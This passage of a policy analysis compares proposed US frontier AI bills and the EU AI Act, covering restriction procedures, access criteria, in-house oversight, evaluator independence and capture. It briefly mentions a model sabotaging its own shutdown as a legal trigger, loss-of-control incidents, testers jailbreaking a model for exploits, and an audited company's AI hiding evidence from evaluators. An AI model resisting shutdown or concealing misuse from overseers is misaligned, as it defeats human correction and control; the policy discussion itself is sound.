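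Companies reportedly asked Congress and regulators for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The proposal renewed accusations that the companies were forming a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials were also sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

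Kanter's answer fits some kinds of cooperation better than others. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they left out prices, customers and business plans. AI companies could likewise tell one another about jailbreaks, dangerous behaviour and better tests, and each could still decide alone what to build and sell. The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether AI companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

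Shared safety thresholds are harder to classify. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that companies helping to set the threshold for a dangerous capability also influence when a competitor's model may go on sale. Leading companies could set a threshold just above what their own models can do and just below what a challenger is about to release. A threshold would be harder to abuse if someone independent of the companies set it and newcomers could pass the same tests without a rival's permission.

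A joint limit on pace would give the companies some shared control of the market, even if they were sincere, because each could hold back the others' products. Felstead prefers a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei also thinks regulation would work best, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Such a law would move control of the pace from the companies to the government, with the same risk of favouritism as government control of release.

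## Which rules could limit access and also check those who hold it?

A law that lets the government stop dangerous models takes some power away from AI companies but gives it to officials who could also abuse it. Several proposals try to check both groups by limiting how officials may restrict a model and requiring some outside scrutiny of how developers use their models in-house. They do much less to help a hospital or researcher who is refused access to a restricted model.

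### The proposals and where they stand

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its developer's in-house use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

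The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). De Mooy describes the draft as an attempt to add the accountability missing from Trump's June order through transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. The draft also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and would have overridden state rules for three years.

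The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a model, but only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage.

Both bills are still in committee and will lapse in January unless this Congress passes them. Lieu wants a vote on his before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in place and add audits of AI that helps build its successors. Democrats will control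 both houses, but Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Amodei's essay of November 30 is an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five principles:

1. Developers assess a model's risks before they train it or use it in-house.
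2. Independent testers examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones.
5. Developers meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The European Union's AI Act is already law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Commission can fine developers, or require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

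### Rules for the decision to restrict

A published threshold makes it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike, because every model that crosses it faces the same review. Most laws base the threshold on computing power because a developer can measure it before training starts. But De Mooy warns that a developer can stay just under the threshold, or add dangerous capabilities later with training that needs little computing power. She would use computing power only to decide which models to examine, and combine it with tests of what they can do. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would not be covered.

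Capability thresholds fit the danger better, but they aren't ready. Pankit Desai, who heads the security company Sequretek, notes in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that Amodei concedes this. Desai argues that nobody can enforce a rule that blocks models above a threshold until someone develops the measures. Anthropic's June framework would start with computing power and move to capabilities later, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

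Requiring written reasons guards against pretexts, because an official who has to record the evidence on the day of the order can't easily change the justification later, and a judge can examine that record. The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding with its factual basis before any final order. It also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by never publishing any.

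Time limits can keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so officials could not keep a model off the market with a string of short orders. Final orders could still go on for years if renewal became routine. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no end date.

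Under the FRONTIER Act, a restriction could still end before a court ruled on it, as the one on Fable did. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. Until a final order follows, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore withdraw a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend the evidence to a judge. Both the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 preview were much shorter than that.

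The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers a quicker route to court. A developer can petition the department within 48 hours, and the petition counts as denied if the department doesn't respond within five days. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for a final order. Under both bills, only the developer can ask the department to reconsider, so a customer who has lost access depends on the developer to object.

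The FRONTIER Act would require that Congress be notified of every order, provisional or final, within three days. This would make it harder to restrict a model secretly, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, and legislators from the president's party may do nothing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override any restriction on a model. Overturning an order would normally take a new law, which the president could veto. If orders expired unless Congress voted to continue them, the president would need Congress's support to keep a restriction in place, but a slow Congress might let a necessary one lapse.

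One clause in the FRONTIER Act, which directly addresses what happened in June, makes the bill's procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action taken on that ground outside the procedure. But officials could avoid the clause by describing the danger as serious rather than imminent, or by citing foreign policy, and then use export controls as before. The clause also does little about a request that a company chooses not to fight.

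### Rules for admission

The two bills, the EU law and Amodei's five principles give applicants no right to fair treatment. An order under the FRONTIER Act may limit use by "particular persons or categories of persons", and the bill has no rule against favouring one group over another. Developers would have to publish the general restrictions on a model when they release it, but they could postpone publication if they gave the model to customers under confidentiality terms for security reasons. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview might qualify, so the public might not learn the terms of the restriction until it had ended.

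De Mooy worries that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access. Published criteria would help them. A usable criterion might be that an applicant maintains software that a hospital or power company depends on, and can repair it within 30 days. A vague criterion such as "strategic importance" would let the company that controls access keep choosing whomever it liked. Rejected applicants would need a reason and an outside reviewer who could order the company to reconsider.

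A ban on discrimination should stop a developer from shutting out competitors and critics, but the motive is rarely clear from a single refusal. An auditor could instead compare admission rates among similar applicants. If a developer admitted 90% of qualified companies that were existing customers and 40% of those that were competitors, it would have to explain the difference. With only a dozen applicants, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, so this check works better for large programmes.

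Security requirements can unintentionally exclude small defenders. A rural hospital, for example, may have no security team and no safe place to run a powerful model. A public agency or an approved security firm could use the model to scan the hospital's systems, and the hospital would get the repairs without needing access itself. The intermediary would also be a gatekeeper, so the same rules should apply to it. Independent researchers need direct access and the right to publish their findings once the developer has had time to fix any dangerous flaw. Otherwise, a developer could cut off anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

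Identity checks create a different risk, because a developer that knows who its vetted users are and keeps their prompts can see which flaws a rival has found or which journalist is investigating it. An independent verifier could check each applicant's documents and tell the developer only that the person qualifies. The verifier would reveal the name if a court ordered it after evidence of misuse. Privacy regulators could enforce a rule requiring this, though it would slow investigations of vetted users who turned out to be attackers.

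### Checks on in-house use

A rule that covered only released models would miss the unreleased ones, which may give developers the most power. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, normally every three months. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours.

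These reports would reveal more about possible accidents than about power. If an executive used an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign or outmanoeuvre a competitor, the company would not have to report it, because it would cause no deaths or property damage. A report on concentration of power would have to cover who uses the model, for what, and how much computing they get. Companies can also treat reports as a formality. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate one as its real policy, and he expects less careful companies to game such requirements.

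Evaluators inside the company could check whether the reports are true. Amodei suggests that they come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, and compares them to bank supervisors. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators access to a very large developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, though it doesn't require them to work inside the company. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. They would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

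Logs would let evaluators check what happened while they were not watching. A log could record who ran which model, how many copies they ran, which safeguards were off, and what the task was. An executive who planned to misuse a model would want to delete the entries, so someone outside the company should hold a copy that nobody inside can alter. Evaluators would probably need AI to search millions of entries. If that AI came from the company they were checking, it could hide evidence of misuse.

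Dividing authority inside a company makes secret misuse harder because more people have to agree to it. For example, a manager from a separate safety team could have to approve any use of a model without refusals and any change to a model's training instructions. That protection disappears if the chief executive can replace the manager. Amodei wants AI companies to go further than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A regulator could help by requiring the company to report whenever it dismisses or overrules someone who holds such a veto.

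Amodei proposes a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to help build its successors, which would limit how fast the developer can extend its lead. An authority could lengthen the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report on his essay. That discretion needs the same limits as a power to block release. An official who held one company back for 180 days and its rival for 60 would give the rival a four-month advantage.

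### A right to equally capable AI

These checks do little to limit the government's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. In June, Amodei proposed a right to AI as capable as the government's, which would help anyone facing adverse official action. He suggested adding it to the law on agency procedure, to due process, or to the constitutional right to a lawyer.

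Suppose an agency uses an unreleased model to search ten years of a small company's emails for violations. Under Amodei's rule, the company could use an equally good model to check the agency's claims and look for evidence in its favour. A judge could pause the case until the company had one. The agency could also comply by switching to a model the public can use, which would give officials a reason to support wider release.

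The company would first have to find out which model the agency had used, and a national security agency would probably refuse to say. Even with an equally capable model, the company might still be at a disadvantage if the agency could afford 10,000 copies and the company only ten. The right would also apply only once the government acted against someone, so it would not help a person who never learned that an agency had analysed her data.

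Suspects' access to AI need not include dangerous capabilities. Someone accused of hacking needs help with the law and the evidence, and a model can provide that help without writing exploits. Fable and Mythos perform almost equally well on ordinary research tasks, which suggests that developers can separate ordinary help from dangerous capabilities.

### What the legal texts contain

The table compares the EU law with the two bills as introduced. In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but does not describe a procedure.

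| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Training worth over $100 million in computing; at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the model | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Grounds for restriction | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Systemic risk or a breach of the rules |
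| Written reasons | Yes | Only in a report to Congress | Yes |
| End date | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | None fixed |
| Court review | Final orders only, apart from constitutional claims | Yes, at once | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| Notice to legislators | Within three days | Yes, with no deadline | None required |
| In-house use | Reports, outside assessment and emergency orders | Only if the developer also offers the model to others | Mostly outside the law unless the model is on the EU market |
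| Outside evaluators | Required for the largest developers | None | The Commission may appoint experts |
| Fair admission to restricted models | None | None | None |

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that the bill applies to systems a developer offers to others. The attack began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model.

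### A worked case

Suppose a law combined the strongest of these safeguards, and a developer finished a model that was unusually good at hacking. A model meets the law's published threshold if it can produce working exploits for at least five of 20 fully updated programs without human help. The agency in charge keeps the programs' names secret so that developers can't train for the test. All the numbers are invented.

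| Day | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model writes nine exploits in the developer's own test. The developer stops using it for AI research for 60 days and lets staff use it only to test and repair software. | Evaluators inside the company see the result and the logs |
| 3 | The developer reports the finding to the agency. | A penalty for late or false reports |
| 7 | Outside testers repeat the test. By getting around the safeguards, they obtain six exploits from the version meant for the public. The best open-weight model manages two. | The testers send their results to both sides at once |
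| 8 | The agency blocks general release for 14 days and publishes its reasons. | The developer can ask for a hearing; Congress hears by day 11 |
| 10 | Defenders begin to get access under published criteria. | Rejected applicants receive reasons and can go to an outside reviewer |
| 22 | A judge allows a further 90 days. | The developer and excluded users can both argue against it |
| 50 | New safeguards cut the public version's score to one exploit. The agency lets the developer release that version. | The testers confirm the score |
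| 90 | A rival publishes the weights of a model that writes six exploits. | Anyone can ask for a review within a week |
| 97 | The developer opens the full version to any defender who can prove that it maintains the code it wants to test. | The outside reviewer handles disputes |
| 112 | The order expires. | The agency needs new evidence and a judge's approval to renew it |

The public waits 50 days for the safer version, much longer than the GPT-5.6 preview lasted, but everyone knows the reason for the wait and what would end it. If the testers had obtained only one exploit on day 7, the score would have been below the threshold and the agency could not have blocked the release. The jailbreak behind Fable's withdrawal in June also produced only one exploit.

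The order can end before defenders have repaired everything. Maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November, so a restriction that ended only when most were fixed could last for years. It would be better to end the order early once a short list of critical systems has been repaired. The rival's release on day 90 is a reason to give small defenders access, since attackers now have a tool almost as good.

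Even after day 112, the developer might reserve its most permissive version for vetted users. A private company doesn't normally have to sell to everyone, but the law could require it to publish its reasons and a date for reviewing them, and to keep the outside reviewer. Without such a law, the company's restriction could continue unchecked after the government's ended.

The procedure fails if the developer's first test is careless or dishonest, because a score of four on day 0 would trigger nothing. The evaluators inside the company are meant to catch this. The procedure also fails if someone steals the weights, since an order to the developer would no longer keep the model from attackers.

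### Are the checks too slow?

In the worked case, the agency's order takes effect at once and the judge reviews it two weeks later. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary act without first notifying the developer if the danger is too immediate to wait. The checks slow officials down only when they want to extend an order, and by then they have had time to gather evidence.

The longer a procedure takes, the more it can harm the developer. A 45-day order would use up a quarter of a six-month lead. This is a good reason to involve a judge sooner than the FRONTIER Act allows. It is also a reason to restrict only the dangerous capability where possible. The bill permits such narrow orders but doesn't require them.

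Setting up the institutions would cause the worse delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an evaluator, so outside assessment might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. But the Secretary could issue emergency orders from the start, so early orders might rest on the department's own judgement, or on evidence from the developer, unless Congress paid for temporary evaluators.

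No procedure will satisfy people who think the technology is too dangerous to build. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. A ban would remove the question of who may use such a model if every country enforced it.

### Can companies or officials capture the checkers?

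An evaluator whose income depends on a developer has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act makes evaluators disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and another federal office would report on that independence every year. But the developer still chooses which licensed evaluator to hire, so one with a reputation for easy assessments will get the work. The agency could instead assign evaluators, pay them from a fee on all developers and bar them from working for a company they had recently assessed.

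A second evaluator helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of missing or hiding a serious problem. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in 25. If they always fail together, for example because both fear losing the same customer, the chance is still one in five.

The bill also protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Small evaluators might refuse the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless evaluator would risk little more than its licence. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they negligently cause, even when they obey every safety rule. Under that rule, a company that chose a careless evaluator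 could still have to pay damages.

Officials can block an unfriendly company's safe model or ignore a friendly company's dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to one political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security chief but can ignore the advice. The system would be harder to capture if outside testers had to confirm the danger before an order was issued and a judge had to approve any extension. The bill also lets state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue over violations, so a lenient federal administration could not protect a company from every penalty.

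Employees are often the first to know that a test was dishonest or that an executive has bypassed a safeguard. The Great American draft would have protected whistleblowers across the whole industry, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that its sponsors left this protection out of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let an employee report an incident to the government in confidence, but it would not stop the company from firing her if it found out.
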